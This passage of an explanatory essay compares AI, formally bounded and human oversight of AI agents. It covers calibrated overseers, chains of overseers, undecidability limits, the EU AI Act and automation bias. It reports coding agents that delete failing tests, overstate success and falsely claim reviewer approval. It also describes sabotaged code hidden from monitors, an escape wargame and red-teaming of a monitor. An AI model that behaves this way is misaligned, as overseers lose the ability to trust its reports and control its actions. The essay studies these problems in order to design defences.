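Their method does have an advantage if an agent might tamper with the records of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "the records show harm" fit past observations equally well until someone falsifies the records. A cautious enough overseer keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

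### An overseer without goals

LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing Scientist AI, a system that could serve as this kind of overseer. *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts it with today's assistants, which developers train to please users and which may acquire unintended goals as a result. The core of Scientist AI is a predictor trained only to model the world accurately, not to act in it. LawZero's researchers argue that this design can separate understanding from any preference about what happens.

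As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the risk of harm from another system's action and block the action if the risk was too high. A predictor without preferences would have no reason to protect another AI system from shutdown. In its account of a formal safety case, LawZero argues that the honesty that makes the predictions useful also makes deception extremely unlikely, so developers need not trade accuracy for safety. This claim is stronger than the 2024 bound, which does not cover whether training can produce such a predictor. The folder example shows that even an accurate overseer may have to block useful actions when it is uncertain.

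Scientist AI is still in development. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. LawZero may later build a complete alternative to systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Becoming more cautious after each failure

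The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the result of each action to adjust how cautious an agent must be, so it needs no separate set of calibration data. It doesn't try to predict the probability of harm.

1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
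2. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, scores every option. An option's penalty is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback.
3. Software chooses the option with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ is the current level of caution.
4. The software observes the loss, from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for a harmful one, and updates λ:

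new λ = λ + s × (loss − r)

Here r is the harm rate the operator will accept, and s controls the size of each adjustment. With r = 5% and s = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Undoing the effect of one harmful action therefore takes 19 harmless ones, which corresponds to a harm rate of one in 20.

After n actions, the theorem guarantees:

average loss ≤ r + ((L − λ₀)/s + 1)/n

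where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and L is the level at which the software always chooses the fallback. If L = 3 and λ₀ = 0, the limit is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.1% after 10,000.

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations and the overseers are poor judges. The overseers only have to score every other option at least slightly differently from the fallback, because λ can never be high enough to rule out an option with the same score. The fallback must be harmless, and the software must receive reports of any harm. Random errors or short delays in those reports loosen the bound only a little. But if an agent hides a flaw that nobody discovers, the software will record a success and become less cautious.

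Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each task, and about half the time the researchers told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The least thorough solution was the fallback, and the researchers knew which solutions they had sabotaged.

| Accepted rate of harm | Vulnerable solutions used | Tasks solved |
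|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the harm close to the chosen rate, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. These figures imply that if an operator used the most thorough solution on a random 9% of tasks and the fallback on the rest, 5% of the solutions used would be vulnerable and about 13.5% of tasks would be solved. The ten overseers raised the share of tasks solved to 14.3%, or roughly two more tasks out of 300. The guarantee comes from the update rule, so meeting the target is not evidence that the overseers can recognise sabotage.

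They were more useful in a text-based adventure game in which an agent could lie, steal or betray others to get ahead. With a 15% target, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about as well as it did without oversight. With a 5% target, the rate was 6.2% after 100 steps, which the theorem allows because the limit is looser early on.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent that destroyed a company's only database on its first action could still stay within the bound, because the rule becomes stricter only after the damage.

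### How well might a chain of overseers work?

A weak overseer might supervise a much stronger system through a chain. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then checks the next, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would succeed by having models compete as overseers and as systems trying to evade them. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess:

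chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − G)/400))

Here G is the overseer's rating at the task and E is the evader's. The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind.

A chain replaces one large gap with several smaller ones, but every step must succeed. Suppose overseeing is no easier than evading for models of equal ability. One step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed 6% of the time. If the task instead gives overseers a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps together succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the success rate falls back to 52%. A longer chain therefore helps only when the task favours the overseer, and even then too many steps lower the success rate.

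Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of four games to estimate how skill at each increases with general ability. They then calculated the success rate of the best chain when the final system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
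| Mafia | Find the secret killer among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

In debate, a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, which helps explain why that figure looks much better than the rest. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows. In the code game, stronger models gained more as attackers than as overseers, mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. The flaws in those programs were no harder to detect.

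These percentages are estimates from fitted lines, not guarantees. The researchers measured only single steps of oversight and calculated the success rates for chains by multiplying the rates for each step, which assumes that the steps are independent. The models were also following instructions to deceive in simplified games, and the researchers took the models' general ability scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. An operator could use the same approach to compare possible chains, but would have to test the chosen chain as a whole before relying on its estimated success rate.

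## What can formal constraints not guarantee?

Some guarantees are impossible for any overseer, even though better models might strengthen a chain of overseers. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Several papers use this result to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI.

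### Why no checker can judge every program

No checker can always solve the halting problem. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

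*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this result to harm in a four-step proof.

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program that may or may not stop. Write a new program that runs it in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if the original stops, and otherwise does none.
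4. The harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and delete a company's database if it finds one. The program is harmless because no counterexample exists, but nobody knew this for certain until Wiles proved the theorem. A checker that worked for every program would have to settle all such questions automatically.

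However, Alfonseca and colleagues define containment strictly, requiring the control system to stop a machine whenever it would do harm and to let it act otherwise. An overseer that blocked everything would prevent all harm from the machine's actions but would not meet this definition. The theorem therefore rules out an overseer that always judges correctly, but does not rule out one that prevents harm by also blocking some harmless actions. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) similarly notes that an algorithm can still solve the halting problem for some programs.

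Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of telling whether a program will ever stop with tiny programs for a theoretical computer that has only a few internal states. When they wrote, about 40 of the five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled them all with a proof verified by the proof checker now called Rocq. There is still no general method, and one six-state program takes more than 10^36,534 steps to stop, far too many to run one by one.

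*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the same theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. Their behaviour as a whole may be, but an operator can still be certain about part of it. For example, a spending cap keeps an agent's total purchases below $10,000 even though nobody can predict everything it will try to buy.

### What it costs to accept only proved programs

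The usual reply to the undecidability argument is that an operator can reject any program that comes without a valid proof, and so does not have to judge every program. Even the Fermat program could pass if its author attached a proof of the theorem.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring that the systems always stop. But operations that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. Reading a private file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but doing one after the other can leak the file, so the proof has to cover the combination. A time limit guarantees that a program stops, but the program can still do harm before then, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only nine seconds.

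Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for superintelligence. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine meant to solve problems like epidemics would need a general programming language and data about the whole world. The point about data is much stronger than the point about languages, which is weak. The seL4 kernel is written in C, a general language. The operator restricts which programs may run, but programmers can use any language for which they can write proofs.

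The main drawback of requiring a proof of safety is that the operator also rejects safe programs that nobody has proved safe. Suppose a company receives 1,000 safe software updates a month and its AI system can prove 95% of them safe. The other 50 have to wait, and if one of them fixes a serious security flaw, the delay is dangerous too. A person could approve the exceptions, but the guarantee would not cover them.

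Checking proofs also takes time. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could record which proofs it has checked, so it verifies each program only once. This would help with programs that people run repeatedly, but less with an agent that keeps writing new ones. Other advocates add that developers can design software to be easy to verify, instead of trying to verify existing software.

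### A true statement that a trusted AI cannot make

An overseer that may answer "don't know" can avoid the contradiction in the halting problem. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, prove that this has a cost as well. They use three strict definitions:

- An AI system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
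- A group of people trust the system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

No system can meet all three. In the simplest version of the proof, a system called A has to say whether programs always stop. Consider this program:

ask A whether this program always stops; if A answers "yes", run forever; otherwise stop

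If A answered "yes", the program would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate system therefore never answers "yes", so the program always stops, provided that A always responds. "No" would also be false, so A has to answer "don't know", even though anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof that the program stops.

The same method works for harm. If a program does something harmful whenever A calls it harmless, then an accurate A can never call it harmless, even though the program is harmless. Allowing A to give probabilities does not help. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that if A always responds and its probabilities are right to within 25 percentage points, some program stops at least 99% of the time but A never gives an answer about it. A time limit does not remove the problem either. A would need almost a trillion steps to answer whether a certain program stops within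 a trillion steps, while a person who trusts A could answer with a short proof.

The theorem does not show that people reason better than machines. The person succeeds by assuming that A is accurate, and if that assumption is false, the conclusion may be false too. One could also write a program that asks a particular mathematician whether it will stop and then does the opposite. She could not answer correctly, although colleagues who trusted her could, so by this standard she does not reason at human level either. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Training a new version of A to handle the program that the old version could not would not refute the theorem, because someone could write another program that consults the new version.

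An AI overseer cannot correctly predict a program that consults it and does the opposite of what it predicts, but this matters little in practice. The overseer can answer "don't know", and the operator can then block the program. Few useful programs behave this way. An agent with access to a copy of its overseer might write one, but the operator would probably want to block that program anyway.

In an earlier version of *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) used "safe" for what they now call "accurate", and "AGI" for "human-level reasoning". The newer terms are better because a system that never says anything false could still help someone build a weapon, and a system could be more capable than any person at nearly everything while failing on a few puzzles about itself.

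### Does the argument rule out every verifier?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much broader claim that no algorithm can certify that a truly general AI system will stay safe as it modifies itself, and that a chain of AI supervisors cannot solve this problem.

The classical theorems Gumbau Mezquita starts from are sound. Rice's theorem, for instance, extends Turing's result to every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs. He is also right that exhaustive checking is impractical even though real computers have finite memory. A memory of 300 bits can be in about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

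He also warns that a system can pass every test and still be unsafe. Suppose developers test a system on questions 1 to 100, and it answers them all safely but would answer question 101 unsafely. They add question 101 to the tests, but by then the system has changed and would fail on question 102 instead. If this continues, the system passes the tests at every stage but is never safe. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly argue that tests can prove the presence of problems but not their absence.

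Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about tests covers only verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite number of inputs. He argues that any verifier that finishes must work this way, but a proof checker finishes without doing so. The proof about the bank's transfer function covered every possible amount by considering two cases, without running the function.

His argument about supervisors depends on the same mistake. He assumes that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, and that it also modifies itself. But a proof checker with a few hundred lines of code can check the work of a far more capable system, and an operator can leave the checker unchanged.

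His own example contradicts another of his results, which states that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will be safe in its next version, unless the system has stopped changing. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification removes its answers to every input except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

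Gumbau Mezquita argues more convincingly that a self-modifying system would have to pause for verification after each change, because otherwise the new version would act before anyone had checked it. Operators could apply this rule to any AI system, whether or not they use proofs.

### Can an AI system prove that its successor is safe?

If people leave the approval of new versions to the AI system itself, a different problem arises. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "the system can prove P". The theorem states:

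if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P

A proof system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a limit on self-trust. For example, a consistent system cannot prove the false statement 1 = 2, so it cannot prove "if I can prove 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" either. It therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

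The theorem applies to systems that can handle basic arithmetic and reason about their own proofs in the usual way. Its proof uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If the system can prove this sentence, then P is true."

1. If the system can prove S, it can also prove that it has done so, and these two facts together give a proof of P. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □P.
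2. Suppose the system also proves □P → P. Then it proves □S → P.
3. This is exactly what S states, so the system has proved S.
4. The system can verify that it has proved S, so it proves □S. With step 2, this gives P.

Suppose an AI system acts only after proving that the action is safe, and is building a successor that follows the same rule with the same logic. It can prove that the successor will act only when it has a safety proof. To approve the successor, it must also prove that such proofs are always right, but it cannot prove this about its own logic. It could approve a successor with a slightly weaker logic, but that successor would need a weaker one still for the next. If the first system had 100 extra axioms, each stating that the logic without it is reliable, each generation would drop one, and they would run out after 100 generations.

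The obstacle disappears if the successor must submit a proof for each action, because the first system can then check the proof instead of trusting the successor's future judgment. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a system that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Proof-carrying code avoids the obstacle in the same way, because people choose the checker, which never has to approve its own replacement.

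Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and presents two logics that avoid this.

Agents could also rely on probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch proofs that certain idealised agents would never prefer to modify themselves. But these proofs rely on strong assumptions. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. An agent that expects to press red the other time will press red now, and would do better if it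 changed how it makes decisions. One of the proofs assumes that such situations never arise, an assumption Demski and colleagues themselves call "bold and unjustifiable". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes it as plausible that a system could trust its own estimates when they rest on arguments weaker than proofs, but later arguments might overturn those estimates.

Existing coding agents that rewrite their own code do not try to prove that the changes are safe. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that recent methods favour versions that score well on programming benchmarks, even though those scores do not reliably predict which versions will lead to the best successors. Proofs would be most valuable for a system that changed itself very often. For a 99% chance that a million changes are all safe, the chance of any one being unsafe would have to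 be no more than about one in 100 million, and no realistic amount of testing could establish that.

### Harms that nobody can define exactly

A proof can establish only what someone has stated precisely. Suppose a company wants to guarantee that its chatbot never manipulates users. A rule against false statements would still let the chatbot show a real photograph in a misleading context. A rule against changing people's opinions would stop it from teaching them anything. So the company could prove that its chatbot follows a precise rule, and the chatbot could still manipulate users.

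Harm to other people's systems is also hard to specify. Engineers may be able to prove that a program withstands every possible input, but an ordinary request from that program might trigger an unknown flaw in a database elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, they would need a complete description of every system the program could reach.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that provable safety can bring "huge wins" even with properties that are easy to specify. A first step could be to turn existing safety rules, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, into rules that software can check. This is sensible for particular machines, but it does not show that proofs can prevent every serious harm from AI. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk he gave in a personal capacity, that he likes formal verification but that many papers on it "substantially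 over-claim".

### Proofs about the physical world

Even when people can specify the harm, they may not be able to model what causes it. Engineers used an exhaustive method to check part of the software that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out certain design errors, but it could not show that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed. If software caused a fifth of those failures, eliminating every software error would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

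Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Whether a new virus would harm people depends on its effects on a body with about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell. Modeling a body also requires data about it. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, enough to fill more than a thousand ordinary laptops.

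Advocates of provable safety answer that known physics covers nearly everything in everyday life, and that engineers routinely use simpler models with safety margins. Such models work for bridges because engineers can measure how much weight steel bears. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of how an unfamiliar virus affects a body, and calculating the effects from the underlying physics is impractical.

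A stricter rule can sometimes remove the need for a prediction. For example, a DNA synthesizer could make only sequences on an approved list. Software can easily check whether a sequence is on the list, but a researcher with a harmless new sequence would have to wait for someone to approve it.

A proof about a machine's design also does not show that a particular machine matches that design. The manufacturer might have made a mistake or added a hidden component. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the company is running the version it verified. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals include hardware that runs only programs with valid proofs, but someone would have to inspect that hardware and keep checking that nobody had altered it. People who rely on the machine therefore have to trust whoever built or inspected it.

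## How does human approval compare?

Formal constraints still depend on people to write the rules and inspect the machines that enforce them. People could also oversee an agent directly instead of using an AI overseer. How well this works depends largely on what they have to decide and how often.

### Approving, watching and auditing

Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a shop. An employee could approve every refund before the shop pays it, which would put a human in the loop. A supervisor could instead watch the refunds on a screen and have a button to stop the agent. Or an auditor could read some of last week's refunds, along with the AI overseer's verdicts on them.

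These arrangements fail differently when people stop paying attention. If the employee goes to lunch, no refunds go out, but they continue if the supervisor does. The auditor is always too late to prevent a bad refund, but has time to examine it properly and does not slow the agent down. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a form of auditing that AI companies use for their own agents, in which human reviewers judge the transcripts that AI monitors have flagged.

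### What European law requires

The best-known legal rule on the subject is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

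- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, so it may be enough for a person to watch the system and be able to intervene. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law.

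Article 14 specifies "natural persons", so an AI overseer cannot satisfy it alone. But providers may build oversight measures into the system, so AI monitors and fixed limits can support the people in charge. Human oversight is meant to deal mainly with risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity.

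Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending regulation postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that has put a type of system on the market by the relevant date can generally keep selling that type under the old rules until it significantly changes the design.

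### How well do people catch errors?

Research on automation bias is much older than AI agents. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than participants with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not pointed out, and they followed its bad advice when other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

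Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, drew on such evidence in a 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch.

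Attention also faded in Anthropic's test of Claude Code, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The AI monitor's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that counts on its programmers to approve every command may therefore have much less human oversight than it thinks.

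People reject more often when they have a more meaningful decision to make. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. The higher rate suggests that people read the plans, but it does not prove that they catch dangerous ones, because some of the rejections were probably about style or priorities.

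The comparison is weaker because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with the AI monitor. But another AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

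Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which an early version of auto mode did much worse. Across 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to change computer systems, it failed to stop 81% of the risky actions. Many never reached the monitor because the agent carried them out by editing files in the user's project, which the software allows automatically. Ambiguous cases are harder than obviously dangerous commands, and people might also have done badly on them. Still, the result shows that the 89% catch rate in Anthropic's study depends heavily on the choice of test cases.

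### Does using AI make people worse overseers?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and so is less prepared to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents.

People who rely on an AI agent can lose the ability to check its work. A programmer who stops writing code becomes less familiar with the code the agent produces, and finds it harder to spot even simple faults. Beginners may never learn to spot them. Experienced developers start to take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. A company could eventually have nobody left who understands the work well enough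 to check it.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on signs of users' approval. A tired user approves work that looks confident and is easy to skim, so training may teach the agent to produce more work like that, which makes careful review even harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as developers count an approval as evidence that the work was good.

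The evidence that overseers lose attention during a long session is stronger than the evidence that they permanently lose skill. One objection to both claims is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow as they happen. This distinction is fair, but theirs is a position paper that draws on studies from many fields, and it does not measure the same overseers before and after years of working with agents.

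Some of their remedies are easy to adopt. Reviewers can regularly do the underlying work without AI, take breaks, and rotate between tasks. They can write down their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it does not influence them. An employer can plant known errors among the real cases and see whether the reviewers notice. This test gives direct evidence of how well the oversight works, which is what Green wanted agencies to provide. But it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers will have good reason to object if the results affect their pay.

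### The case for keeping people involved

Accountability is one reason to keep people involved. A court can question a person who approved an action, and an employer can retrain or dismiss them. An AI overseer cannot answer for its decisions in this way, although the company that deployed it can. But accountability is worth little if the person is mainly there to take the blame for decisions they had no realistic chance to understand, as when someone has to approve 300 commands a day.

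People are also useful in cases the rules do not cover, such as when an airline customer asks for compensation in words the software does not recognise. A manager might realise that a legal email to a grieving customer would be cruel, or that the agent has competently finished a task nobody wants any more. An AI overseer can often make such judgments too, but it can only infer what the company wants, while a person has the authority to decide.

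A third argument for human approval is that no person learned from the same data and scoring as the agent, so one could reasonably expect people to catch what an AI overseer misses. Anthropic's test offers a rough check of this, because it recorded who blocked each of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | People blocked it | People approved it |
|---|---|---|
| AI monitor blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| AI monitor allowed it | 6 | 110 |

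People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the monitor also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands that the monitor missed thus seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, perhaps because they looked routine. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so the testers were not a useful second check. However, they were inattentive and busy with other work, and a specialist with ten minutes for each case might do far better.

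An overseer who reads only an AI-written summary gives up much of this independence. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to accept their AI analysts' findings without checking all of them.

### Human, AI and formally bounded oversight compared

The table compares human approval of every action with an AI overseer whose verdict is final, and with oversight inside limits that software enforces.

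| | Human approval | Unconstrained AI oversight | Formally bounded oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because the agent waits for a person | Fast enough to check actions as they happen | Very fast once the limits exist, but writing or proving them can take weeks |
| Coverage | Any kind of action, but only as many as people can read | Nearly everything that the records show | Every action that passes through the checkpoint, but only harms that the limits describe |
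| Typical failure | Approving out of habit | Missing or excusing harm, sometimes through the same mistake as the agent | Allowing a harm that no rule covers, or blocking useful work |
| Dependence on a specification | Low, because people can use common sense | Low to moderate, because ordinary-language instructions are enough | High, because a wrong rule gives a false guarantee |
| Accountability | A named person, if that person could understand the decision | The company, although nobody made the particular decision | Whoever wrote and approved the limits |

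Formal limits are the only option whose protection does not weaken with repeated attempts, but they cannot detect a harm that nobody described. People and AI overseers can detect such harms, but not reliably. An operator who relies on only one of the three is therefore poorly protected. Because they fail in different ways, combining them can work much better, provided that the weaker parts cannot override the stronger ones.

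### A combined design for a coding agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The company could oversee the agent as follows.

1. Fixed limits apply to everything. The agent works on a copy of the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the company's computers. It has no password for the customer database or the backups, and it can connect only to approved websites.
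2. An AI overseer examines each action that the limits allow. It can block the action or refer it to a person, but it cannot grant an exception to the limits.
3. An engineer decides the referred cases. The limits also require an engineer to approve every release of new code to customers, whatever the overseer thinks of it.
4. Engineers review a random sample of the actions that the overseer let through.

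An action takes effect only if:

the limits allow it, and the overseer does not block it, and (it needs no human approval, or an engineer approves it)

The overseer can therefore only block actions that the limits would otherwise allow. If it fails completely, the agent can still do only what the limits allow without approval. The company should set the limits so that it can undo anything the agent does without approval. The limits need upkeep, though. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration.

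Suppose the agent has to fix a fault in the shop's discount codes. It edits the software and runs some tests, and nobody interrupts it. It then tries to copy the customer database to get realistic test data, but can't because it has no password. Next it asks to install a library whose name differs by one letter from a popular library's. The limits allow this because the library comes from an approved website, but the overseer notices the odd spelling and refers the request to an engineer.

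Finally, the agent deletes a test that it cannot get to pass and reports that all the tests succeed. This happens in practice. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. Severe cases of evading oversight were about as common, and some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Ordinary software should therefore record the approvals and show the engineer which tests have been deleted, so that the engineer does not have to rely on the agent's account of either.

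#### When should the overseer block, and when should it ask?

Referring a case to a person can make the system less safe than blocking the action. Suppose the agent attempts 100 harmful actions within the limits, and the overseer recognises 83 of them. If it blocks all 83, 17 get through. If it refers all 83 to engineers who wrongly approve 30% of them, another 25 get through, for a total of 42. The overseer should block an action when the danger is clear and blocking it would cause little disruption, since the agent can usually find another way to do its job. It should refer a case when the answer depends on something only a person can settle, such as whether the company wants to delete an old product range.

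Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises similar questions. Apollo, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's monitor at Anthropic's request by inserting harmful steps into records of real coding sessions. One open question is whether a monitor should step in when the agent writes a risky change or only when it is about to run or publish it. Blocking early stops a lot of harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene. In the shop's design, the sandbox makes waiting safer because a risky change doesn't affect customers until it is released. The paper also leaves open what counts as a user's permission during a task that runs for days.

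After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because an improvement can also make a monitor miss attacks it used to catch, an operator should repeat old tests after each change.

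#### How much work is left for people?

If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, checking them all would take 167 hours, or about 21 full-time engineers. If the overseer instead refers 40 actions a day to engineers, who spend five minutes on each and two minutes on each of 30 randomly chosen actions, they would need a little over four hours a day, plus the time for reviewing releases.

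The random sample measures what the overseer misses, which its own alarms cannot reveal. If a share b of the actions it lets through are harmful, and a reviewer recognises a harmful action with probability h, the chance of finding none in n sampled actions is:

(1 − bh)ⁿ

After ten working days the engineers have checked 300 actions. If 1% of actions were harmful (b = 1%), a perfect reviewer would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of finding no harmful ones. Finding none is therefore fairly strong evidence that fewer than 1% of the actions are harmful. If the reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions (h = 50%), the same result is equally strong evidence only that fewer than 2% are harmful. The company can estimate h by planting harmful examples, as long as they resemble the real ones.

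Even 1% would mean about 100 harmful actions a day. To support a limit of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, reviewers who made no mistakes would have to check about 30,000 sampled actions and find none harmful, which would take 1,000 working days at this rate. Sampling can show that ordinary mistakes are under control, but it cannot show that the agent will never try to delete the database, so the agent must not have the password it would need to do so.

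Releasing new code is the weakest point in the design. A subtle flaw in the code breaks none of the fixed limits, the AI overseer may be prone to the same error that produced it, and a busy engineer may approve it. The company can make review easier by releasing small changes, and can require a machine-checked proof for the few parts where a flaw would be disastrous, such as code that handles payments. For everything else, it needs a quick way to restore the previous version.

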